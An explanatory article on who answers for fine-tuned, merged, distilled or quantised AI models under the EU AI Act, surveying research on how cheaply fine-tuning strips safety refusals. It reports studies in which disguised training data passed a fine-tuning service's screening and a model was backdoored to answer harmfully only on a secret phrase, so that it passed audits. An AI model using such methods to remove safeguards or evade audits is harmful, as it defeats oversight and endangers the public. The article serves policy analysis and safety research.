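# Who answers for AI models fine-tuned, merged or distilled from other models

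## How released models are turned into new ones

A derivative of an AI model is a second model built from the first one's weights or trained on its answers. Developers make derivatives because training a language model from scratch can take weeks on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, while adapting a finished one can take an afternoon. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading website for publishing and downloading models. People have retrained thousands of downloadable text models specifically to disable the safeguards that stop them from helping with harm, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

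Large developers usually test a powerful model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, but those tests apply only to the version they released. Once someone else changes the model, it would need new tests, and it is often unclear who should run them. The answer depends partly on law and partly on how people make derivatives.

### Weights, and who can change them

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. The adjustable numbers inside the function are called weights, or parameters, and a model may have 70 billion of them. A working model differs from a useless one of the same design only in its weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and change it.

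To train a model, a developer starts with random weights, feeds in text, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the correct next token more likely. The first and longest stage, pre-training, uses trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. It produces a base model, which encodes a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Later stages, together called post-training, use much less data to train the model to answer questions, reason at length and refuse some requests.

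Few developers publish what each stage costs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training, with two short follow-up stages, took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 top-end chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run comes to $2.75 million. The difference in data is much larger. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the model family's pre-training at 5.93 trillion tokens and its post-training at 45 billion, less than one per cent as much. Post-training took a larger share of the time than of the data because the team ran its stages several times at different settings. Anyone who downloads the finished weights gets the benefit of the pre-training without paying for it.

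A model is open-weight if outsiders can download its weights. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, over half of commercially available models were open-weight by April 2025. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders send text in and get text back. Some owners also sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads examples and the owner trains and hosts the resulting model. The owner can then inspect the examples and withdraw the model. The other way to build a new model from a closed one is to train another model on its answers.

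A developer may need to withdraw a model after release, which it cannot do once the weights are public. OpenAI went back to the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs do not help either, because a user who runs the model at home can leave them out.

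### Four ways to make a derivative

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. It changes the model's weights but not its size. The examples may be questions with good answers, or the modifier may let the model produce its own answers and reward the better ones. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model takes a lot of expensive memory.

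The cheaper method is to train an adapter, a small set of new weights, while leaving the original weights frozen. The most popular kind comes from *LoRA* (2021). A model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. For a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the method adds two thin matrices, *d* × *r* and *r* × *k*, whose product has the same shape as the original. *PLoRA* (2025), which tests ways of training many such adapters at once, tries values of *r* from 8 to 128. With an *r* of 16, the adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 262,144 weights, compared with 67 million in the original. After training, the modifier can add the product to the original matrix, which leaves an ordinary file of weights no bigger than before. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training by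 a factor of three. The amount of computation falls much less, because every training example still passes through all the frozen weights. Even so, Casper and colleagues estimate that undoing a model's safety training can take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, in the simplest case by averaging them. The models need to share a design and are usually fine-tunes of one base model. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) reports a typical experiment, in which copies of a small language model are fine-tuned separately for eight tasks and then merged into one model meant to do all eight. The simple methods need no training data or specialised chips, only enough memory to hold the files. Original developers also merge models. For example, Ettinger and colleagues ran one stage of Olmo 3's training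 twice in parallel and merged the results.

**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can be a new network or somebody else's open-weight model, and it learns to behave more like the teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights. The developer pays for the teacher's answers and the student's training run. Distillation is the method that works on closed models, and distilled models are also the hardest to count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, classifies a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, so a student trained from scratch on a rival's answers would count as an original.

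**Quantisation** stores each weight with fewer digits. A 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 at 4 bits, which fits on a single large graphics chip. The basic version needs no examples and hardly any computing. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, lists quantisation among the alterations that affect a model's behaviour, most likely for the worse. It also marks money, computing and data as measures that do not apply to quantisation, so the size of the change has to be measured another way, such as by the number of bits removed.

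### Training compute

For the other methods, regulators have mostly settled on one number. Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). For a standard language model there is a shortcut, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

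C ≈ 6PD

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from what happens to each weight for each token. Computing the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working backwards from the error to see how the weight should change takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

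6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its provider. The model discussed here falls slightly below that threshold. The European Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as the rough threshold for a general-purpose model, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

The shortcut gives only a rough estimate. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a 70-billion-parameter model, instead counts each major operation separately and arrives at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their weights, so *UberWeb* (2026) counts only that fraction as P. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, takes more compute per token because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. To account for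 this, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) raises the shortcut's multiplier from six to about ten.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For Olmo 3's main pre-training run, the published figures give about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula and about 1.4 × 10²⁴ by the hardware method, if the chips are assumed to have worked at their normal rate throughout. The recorded days include crashes and restarts, which account for most of the gap. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent.

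By the same formula, fine-tuning all the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the compute used in its original training. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that under the EU's indicative test, a modifier takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one, so equal amounts of compute can have very different effects.

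### A chain of custody

In an invented example, a firm called Northgate trains a 70-billion-parameter model, Alder, and releases the weights. A second firm, Medway, fine-tunes Alder on a billion tokens of clinical text and publishes the result as Alder-Clinic. A hobbyist who likes Alder-Clinic's knowledge but not its tone merges it with someone else's fine-tune of Alder for fiction writing, and uploads the result as Alder-Blend. A start-up downloads Alder-Blend, quantises it to save on hardware, and uses it in an app that answers patients' questions.

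Northgate has tested Alder, perhaps thoroughly. It may even have fine-tuned Alder on harmful tasks to see what an attacker could get from it, though that would be unusual. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Medway has tested how well Alder-Clinic answers clinical questions, because that is what its customers want. It may well not have checked whether the model still refuses requests that Alder refused, although even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour. In principle, a developer such as Northgate could work out how far a given amount of fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour and allow for that before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that does this and are sceptical that one will appear soon.

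Nobody has tested Alder-Blend beyond an evening of chatting. Northgate's test results are for Alder and Medway's are for Alder-Clinic, so they reveal little about a mixture made later. Alder-Blend's documentation is probably thinner too. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on a hub, get shorter from one generation of models to the next and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or share-alike ones.

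The start-up, which may never have heard of Medway, tests its app. It is the first party in the chain to run this exact version of the model and the first to know that the users will be patients.

### Duty, ability and liability

The question "Who is responsible for Alder-Blend?" combines three questions: who must assess its risks, who is able to assess them, and who pays if it hurts someone. These have different answers for a derivative model. For a kettle, the answer to all three is usually the manufacturer, which is perhaps why people confuse them.

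The duty to assess comes from statutes, contracts and companies' own policies, and it is easy for no one to have it. Medway's fine-tuning run used thousands of times too little compute to make Medway a provider under the EU's compute test. Northgate's duties apply to Alder.

The ability to assess a model seriously depends on having its weights, having people who know how to test for things like help with biological weapons, and knowing that the model exists. Northgate has the people but no particular reason to notice another upload on a hub. The hobbyist knows Alder-Blend well but has no laboratory. The start-up could hire testers but may not think a patient-information app needs them.

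Liability law governs payment for harm, and the European Commission explicitly states that its guidelines do not apply there. A company can therefore face a claim from an injured patient even if it met every duty in the AI Act or had no duty to assess anything. Casper and colleagues add that long supply chains, often across several jurisdictions, make it harder to establish who is accountable. One argument for giving all three jobs to the same party is that whoever will have to pay has a reason to test first. This argument is weak for hobbyists, who could neither run the tests nor cover the damages.

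## What fine-tuning does to the original developer's safety work

In the invented example, Northgate tested whether Alder refuses dangerous requests, and Medway then changed Alder's weights. Since 2023, researchers have been checking how well results like Northgate's hold up after such a change. They mostly hold up badly, though much depends on how the developer made the model safe and what the modifier is trying to do.

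### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model's refusals survive further training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model with a fine-tuning service. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. Another model, GPT-4, graded the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got the worst grade.

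| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (another set of the same kind) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The fine-tuning run with ten examples on OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents. The companies had used thousands or even millions of examples to train their models to refuse harmful requests.

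For a firm like Medway, the last two rows matter more. Alpaca and Dolly are popular, harmless training sets, yet a single pass through either one weakened both models' refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its earlier training as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for refusal. Most answers still scored better than the worst grade, so a modifier who tried a few awkward questions might notice nothing wrong.

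### Newer and larger models

Both of those models are now obsolete. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a much broader set of 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences against tampering. It applied nine kinds of modification to each model, two of them well-meant, and searched through 40 configurations of each. A score from 0 to 1 measured how fully and convincingly the modified model answered harmful requests.

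They also counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Earlier work had often left out this condition, which excludes models that comply with harmful requests but have lost too much ability to be much use to a criminal. Without it, one Qwen model's accuracy fell from 59 to 18 per cent as its harmfulness score rose.

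Even with the condition, all 21 models scored above 0.74 in their worst case. Larger models did no better in a few preliminary runs. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that raised its 8-billion-parameter relative to 0.83. Well-meant fine-tuning again did some damage, but less. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.35 after well-meant fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

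### Lost safeguards and new capability

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by removing safeguards against harmful output it could already produce, or by adding new harmful capabilities. The evidence that it removes safeguards is much stronger.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured willingness and knowledge separately. For willingness, they counted how often a model complied with dangerous requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover related science. They then multiplied the two:

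effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

A model that answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly but complies with only 4 per cent of dangerous requests scores 0.03. If someone removes its safeguards and compliance rises to 90 per cent, it scores 0.72, although it still answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

In the Llama 3 family, which runs from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests about biology. After researchers removed the safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, ranging from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest, with or without safeguards.

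Nearly all the models scored below 0.05 with safeguards in place, whatever their size, but the score rose with size once safeguards were removed. A developer that tests only the version it releases, and anyone who relies on those tests, would therefore see little difference between a small model and a large one, even though the large one is much more useful to an attacker who removes its safeguards.

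The measure is crude, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless exam questions. Fine-tuning away the safeguards typically lowered scores on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although another technique, which edits the weights without training, avoided this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the exam's biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. The smallest Llama model's score of 55 per cent may therefore reflect little knowledge of biology.

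New capabilities are harder to study, because a large model has usually been trained on a lot of biology already, which makes it difficult to tell what fine-tuning added. Researchers can get around this by training a model with a known gap in its knowledge and measuring what it takes to fill the gap. They have mostly done this to test the filtering of training data as a safeguard, but the results are also the best evidence on how hard it is to add knowledge. These experiments measure how easily a model can catch up with an ordinary model that never had the gap, but they do not show that fine-tuning can take a model well beyond that level.

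### Filtering the training data

The idea behind filtering training data is that nobody can extract from a model what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that could help with weapons. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects.

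The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best post-training defences withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid a post-training defence. This is a real improvement for a company such as Medway, which wants to adapt a model without breaking it.

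Pretraining data filtering is less effective as a barrier to someone with bad intentions. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a fine-tuning run to restore the filtered knowledge takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. It uses about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the EU's compute test misses the removal of refusals. On the figures above, it also misses the restoration of filtered knowledge.

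Maiwald and colleagues also experimented with protein models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Biologists use these models to design new proteins, and developers usually release them with open weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, without any viral proteins, and then fine-tuned them on viral proteins. The largest model needed at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than $80 of computing, to match a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. By the standard formula, that is under half a per cent of the compute used in its pre-training. The cost excludes the work of finding suitable data, which is easy for proteins because most of the data is public. For other subjects, finding the data may be harder than the fine-tuning.

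Fine-tuning on harmless data from a related subject can also restore some of the ability that filtering removed. The team fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, and this closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still performed better.

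Filters may get better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was only equivalent to cutting the compute to one thirtieth. Undoing the token-level filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

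Their work also answers the objection that filtering leaves a model too ignorant of a subject to learn to handle it carefully. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the one with the finest filter refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it answered other questions normally.

It is unclear whether filters become harder to undo as models grow. Relative to their original training, larger protein models needed more fine-tuning than smaller ones, while Rathi and Radford's larger text models needed less. All these models are tiny by current standards, so neither trend is a safe guide to leading models.

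A more basic limit of filtering is that a user can give the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did about as well as the unfiltered one. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences held when a model was fine-tuned and then given a passage. This limit seems to matter even though someone who already has the right document could read it themselves, because a knowledgeable assistant helps in finding the document and making sense of it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models of whether an ignorant model with a search tool is less useful for real tasks than a well-informed one.

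Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that it works for whole fields of science and engineering, but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking is a difficult case because attacking a computer system requires much of the same knowledge as defending it.

### Training a model to resist changes

The alternative is to leave the knowledge in and make the safeguards harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, a developer might repeatedly simulate an attacker's fine-tuning, adjusting the weights each time so that the attack achieves less. The inventors of such methods often report that the safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. In tests by other people, according to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last for several hundred steps.

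Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven of these defences and applied them to three 8-billion-parameter models. Under full-strength attack, four of the seven made almost no difference on the two models that had already been through post-training. Two others left the Llama models scoring below 10 per cent on the general-knowledge test, down from around 40, and the models still gave harmful answers. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

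The results were better against a much weaker attack, which used a short training run and a small share of harmful examples. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Methods like this might therefore be useful against careless modifiers, who probably far outnumber determined ones, but they aren't dependable enough for anything more.

Developers of open-weight models seem to rarely use these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language-model families released in 2025. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may do such work without describing it, but the commercial incentive is weak because tamper resistance costs money, doesn't improve the model for customers, and doesn't stop a determined attacker.

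Several of the 16 open problems in Casper and colleagues' paper bear directly on whether a developer's tests can cover later versions of its model. Researchers do not agree on which modifications a worst-case test should include. Most have studied fine-tuning, although merging, quantisation and distillation can weaken safeguards too. Researchers also have no settled unit for measuring resistance to modification, which could be expressed in training steps, tokens, compute or human effort. The unit affects how strong a safeguard appears, because withstanding 10,000 training steps can sound impressive even if those steps cost only $50 to run.

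Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make safeguards harder to remove. They also suggest releasing models in stages. A developer could first let outsiders fine-tune a model on its own servers, or keep a few layers of the model private, and watch what people do with it. That would give the developer a chance to fix problems before publishing all the weights.

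### Fine-tuning through a closed service

A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the customer's examples, add safety examples of its own, and test the fine-tuned model before letting anyone use it. Qi and colleagues tried all three on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

Screening the training data worked poorly. The team's 100 harmful examples all passed the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the company's separate moderation tool flagged only 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught all 100. But the team also wrote ten examples that were not overtly harmful, and these passed every check, including GPT-4's. Fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness rate from zero to 87.3 per cent. Screening doesn't help with a dataset like Alpaca, which is harmless. It also requires the owner to read customers' data, which a hospital or law firm may not allow.

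Mixing in safety examples helped more. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. For fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate fell from 31.8 to about 20 per cent. The model was still less safe than before fine-tuning in every case.

Testing the finished model catches accidental damage to its safety training, but a customer can deliberately train a model to pass. Qi and colleagues trained one version to give harmful answers only when a request contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2 per cent in an ordinary test, which is almost normal, and 63.3 per cent when the phrase was present. An auditor who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

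The team told OpenAI about these results before publishing them, and the company may well have tightened its checks since. But Casper and colleagues still consider detecting disguised training data an unsolved problem for fine-tuning services. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights would not remove the underlying weakness, because closed models that customers can fine-tune share it. That is true of the models' refusals, but the owner of a closed model can still monitor how customers use a fine-tuned version and withdraw it if necessary.

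## The EU's one-third compute rule

Medway's fine-tuning may have weakened Alder's refusals without anyone noticing. Whether Medway has any duties under EU law for the result depends mainly on how much computing the fine-tuning used. The test comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published about two weeks before the AI Act's rules for such models took effect on 2 August 2025.

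The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces these rules and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them takes a risk.

### The gap in the Act

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. Every provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and guard against theft of the weights.

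Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, mentions that people may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one. Recital 109 limits the duties that follow from a modification to the modification itself. But the Act does not specify how much someone has to change a model before they become a provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, describes the Commission's guidelines as an attempt to fill that gap.

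Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as a recruitment tool, becomes its provider, but the Act has no equivalent rule for models. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg reject the possibility that only original developers have duties. In their example, an organisation takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system, so nobody would have to assess the result. They conclude, by analogy with Article 25, that at least some modifiers must become providers.

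The Commission reached the same conclusion but wanted the rule to cover as few modifiers as possible. It borrowed from the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do competently), its capabilities or its systemic risk.

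Any one of these is enough. That matters for safeguards, because removing them changes only a model's risk and leaves its generality and capabilities much as they were. However, the Act uses "systemic risk" only for dangers specific to the most capable models, and Alder is below that class. Removing all of Alder's refusals therefore arguably changes nothing that the test covers.

### A third of the original compute

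Companies cannot easily judge whether a change is significant, so the Commission adds what it calls an indicative criterion. A modifier counts as a provider if

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

where C is training compute. Alder took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the modifier trains all the weights, the standard formula applies to both sides:

6 × P × D(modification) > 6 × P × D(original) / 3

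The model has the same number of parameters before and after modification, so 6P cancels and the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. Northgate trained Alder on 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to become a provider.

Medway's fine-tuning run used a billion tokens and took 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the limit. A run on 100 million tokens would take 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the limit.

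These figures vary somewhat with the training method. Training an adapter takes about a third fewer operations per token because it doesn't compute changes to the frozen weights, so the limit would rise to about 7.5 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning uses more operations per token, and with a multiplier of ten instead of six, the limit would fall to 3 trillion.

What counts as training compute also depends on the model's class. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. For a model with systemic risk, it generally counts everything that improved the model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the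 training of any teacher model used for distillation.

### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP) for any other model.

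If Northgate does not disclose Alder's training compute, the lower figure would apply to Alder. At 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the limit for anyone modifying the model would drop from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion, making it about 63 times stricter. Medway would still be far below the new limit.

The fallback is usually stricter for models with systemic risk too. If the original developer used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model, the actual limit is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the fallback. Anyone planning a very large modification therefore has good reason to estimate the original compute. This is often possible because the weights file shows the number of parameters, many developers publish the number of training tokens, and the Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent.

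An earlier version of the rule was much stricter. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft from the Commission department that supervises these models, proposed fixed limits in every case. For general duties, the limit was a third of the proposed threshold for a general-purpose model, which was then 10²² FLOP. The Commission later raised that threshold to 10²³ FLOP after deciding that the smaller models behind the original figure were unrepresentative research projects. It also made the limit for modifiers proportional to the original model's compute.

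| Version of the rule | Limit for Alder, in FLOP | Equivalent in training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 draft | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 7.9 billion |
| Final version, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| Final version, original compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |

Together these changes let someone modify Alder with about 630 times as much training compute as the draft would have allowed. Even under the draft, Medway's run would have used about an eighth of the limit.

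### What a modifier has to do

Suppose Medway did train Alder on 6 trillion tokens and became a provider. Following recital 109, Medway would need to describe only the modification in its technical documentation and cover only the new data in its copyright policy and data summary. Northgate would remain the provider of the original Alder.

If Medway released its weights under a free and open-source licence and charged nothing for them, it could skip the documentation as well. It would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. For a model in Alder's class, crossing the limit does not require a risk assessment, so Medway would not have to look for dangerous capabilities or check that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

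The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified version has it too. Even if the model has an open licence, the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the duties for models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The modifier can argue that its version is no longer among the most capable models, for example because the modification narrowed its abilities, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class. That seems sensible, because the next person can easily remove them.

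It is less clear how much of the original developer's work such a modifier must repeat. The AI Office's draft required a new risk assessment of the whole modified model, drawing on any available information about the original. The final guidelines leave out that sentence but do not limit the systemic-risk duties to the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duties after a significant modification as documenting the changes and the new data, which understates them for models with systemic risk.

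### Changes by the original developer

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and it counts everything the original developer does to the model afterwards as part of the same model. If Northgate used half of Alder's original compute for more post-training and sold the result as Alder 2, the Commission would still consider it the same model.

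The draft would have applied a compute limit to original developers too, but the final version drops it, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, this is because developers make small changes all the time and sometimes market a heavily retrained model under a new name, and nobody yet has a good way to decide which changes matter. Counting every version from one pre-training run as a single model at least gives companies certainty.

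Northgate's duties last for the model's whole life, so it does not escape them this way. It must keep Alder's documentation up to date, and if Alder had systemic risk, Northgate would also have to keep assessing that risk as it changed the model. The same change can therefore have different legal effects depending on who makes it. If Northgate fine-tunes Alder on clinical text, its duties cover the result, but if Medway does the same with downloaded weights, the change creates no duties for either company.

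Original developers can also get more time to comply. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. According to the Service Desk, a model released today may still qualify for that grace period if it descends from an old enough pre-training run.

Fine-tuning through a closed service is a borderline case. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that control of a model's weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. If Alder were closed and Medway uploaded its clinical text to Northgate's service, Northgate would hold the fine-tuned weights and run the model. The Commission could then treat the result as another version of Northgate's own model, however little compute the fine-tuning took. It would decide case by case, and the Service Desk says contracts between the companies can also matter.

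On that reading, OpenAI's duties as owner would cover the attacks that Qi and colleagues ran through its fine-tuning service, but the same attacks on downloaded weights would create no new duties for anyone. This makes some sense, because only the owner of a closed service keeps control of the fine-tuned model.

### Why the Commission chose this test

The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The guidelines use it throughout largely because many companies need to work out whether the rules apply to them, and most can estimate compute without specialist help. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model noticeably and to involve enough new data for copyright to matter.

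For models with systemic risk, the Commission also reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own assessment. The fine-tuning experiments give little support for that, since some of the smallest modifications affected refusals the most.

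The Commission made the limit proportional so that it would treat large and small models equally. Training a large model takes more compute per token, so a fixed limit would restrict large models much more. Under the draft's general limit, someone could train a 7-billion-parameter model on 79 billion tokens but a 700-billion-parameter model on only 790 million.

However, the one-third rule makes the limit depend on how much data the original developer used. The guidelines' examples include a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and another with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. A modifier could train the smaller model on 12 trillion tokens before becoming a provider, but the larger one on only 1.1 trillion. The limit rises automatically as developers train models on more data.

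The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. It states in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Based on the published figures for Olmo 3, for example, someone who took its base model and did all the post-training themselves, including any training to refuse harmful requests, would probably stay below the limit, whether measured by tokens or by chip time.

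### Cheap changes and long chains

The high limit matters because modifications below it can be harmful. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and the fine-tuning run that restored filtered knowledge about biology used about 1/600 of the compute at the one-third limit.

Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a small dataset makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways. They also list changes that no compute limit can cover because they involve no training, such as connecting a model to a collection of documents or giving it instructions that apply to every conversation.

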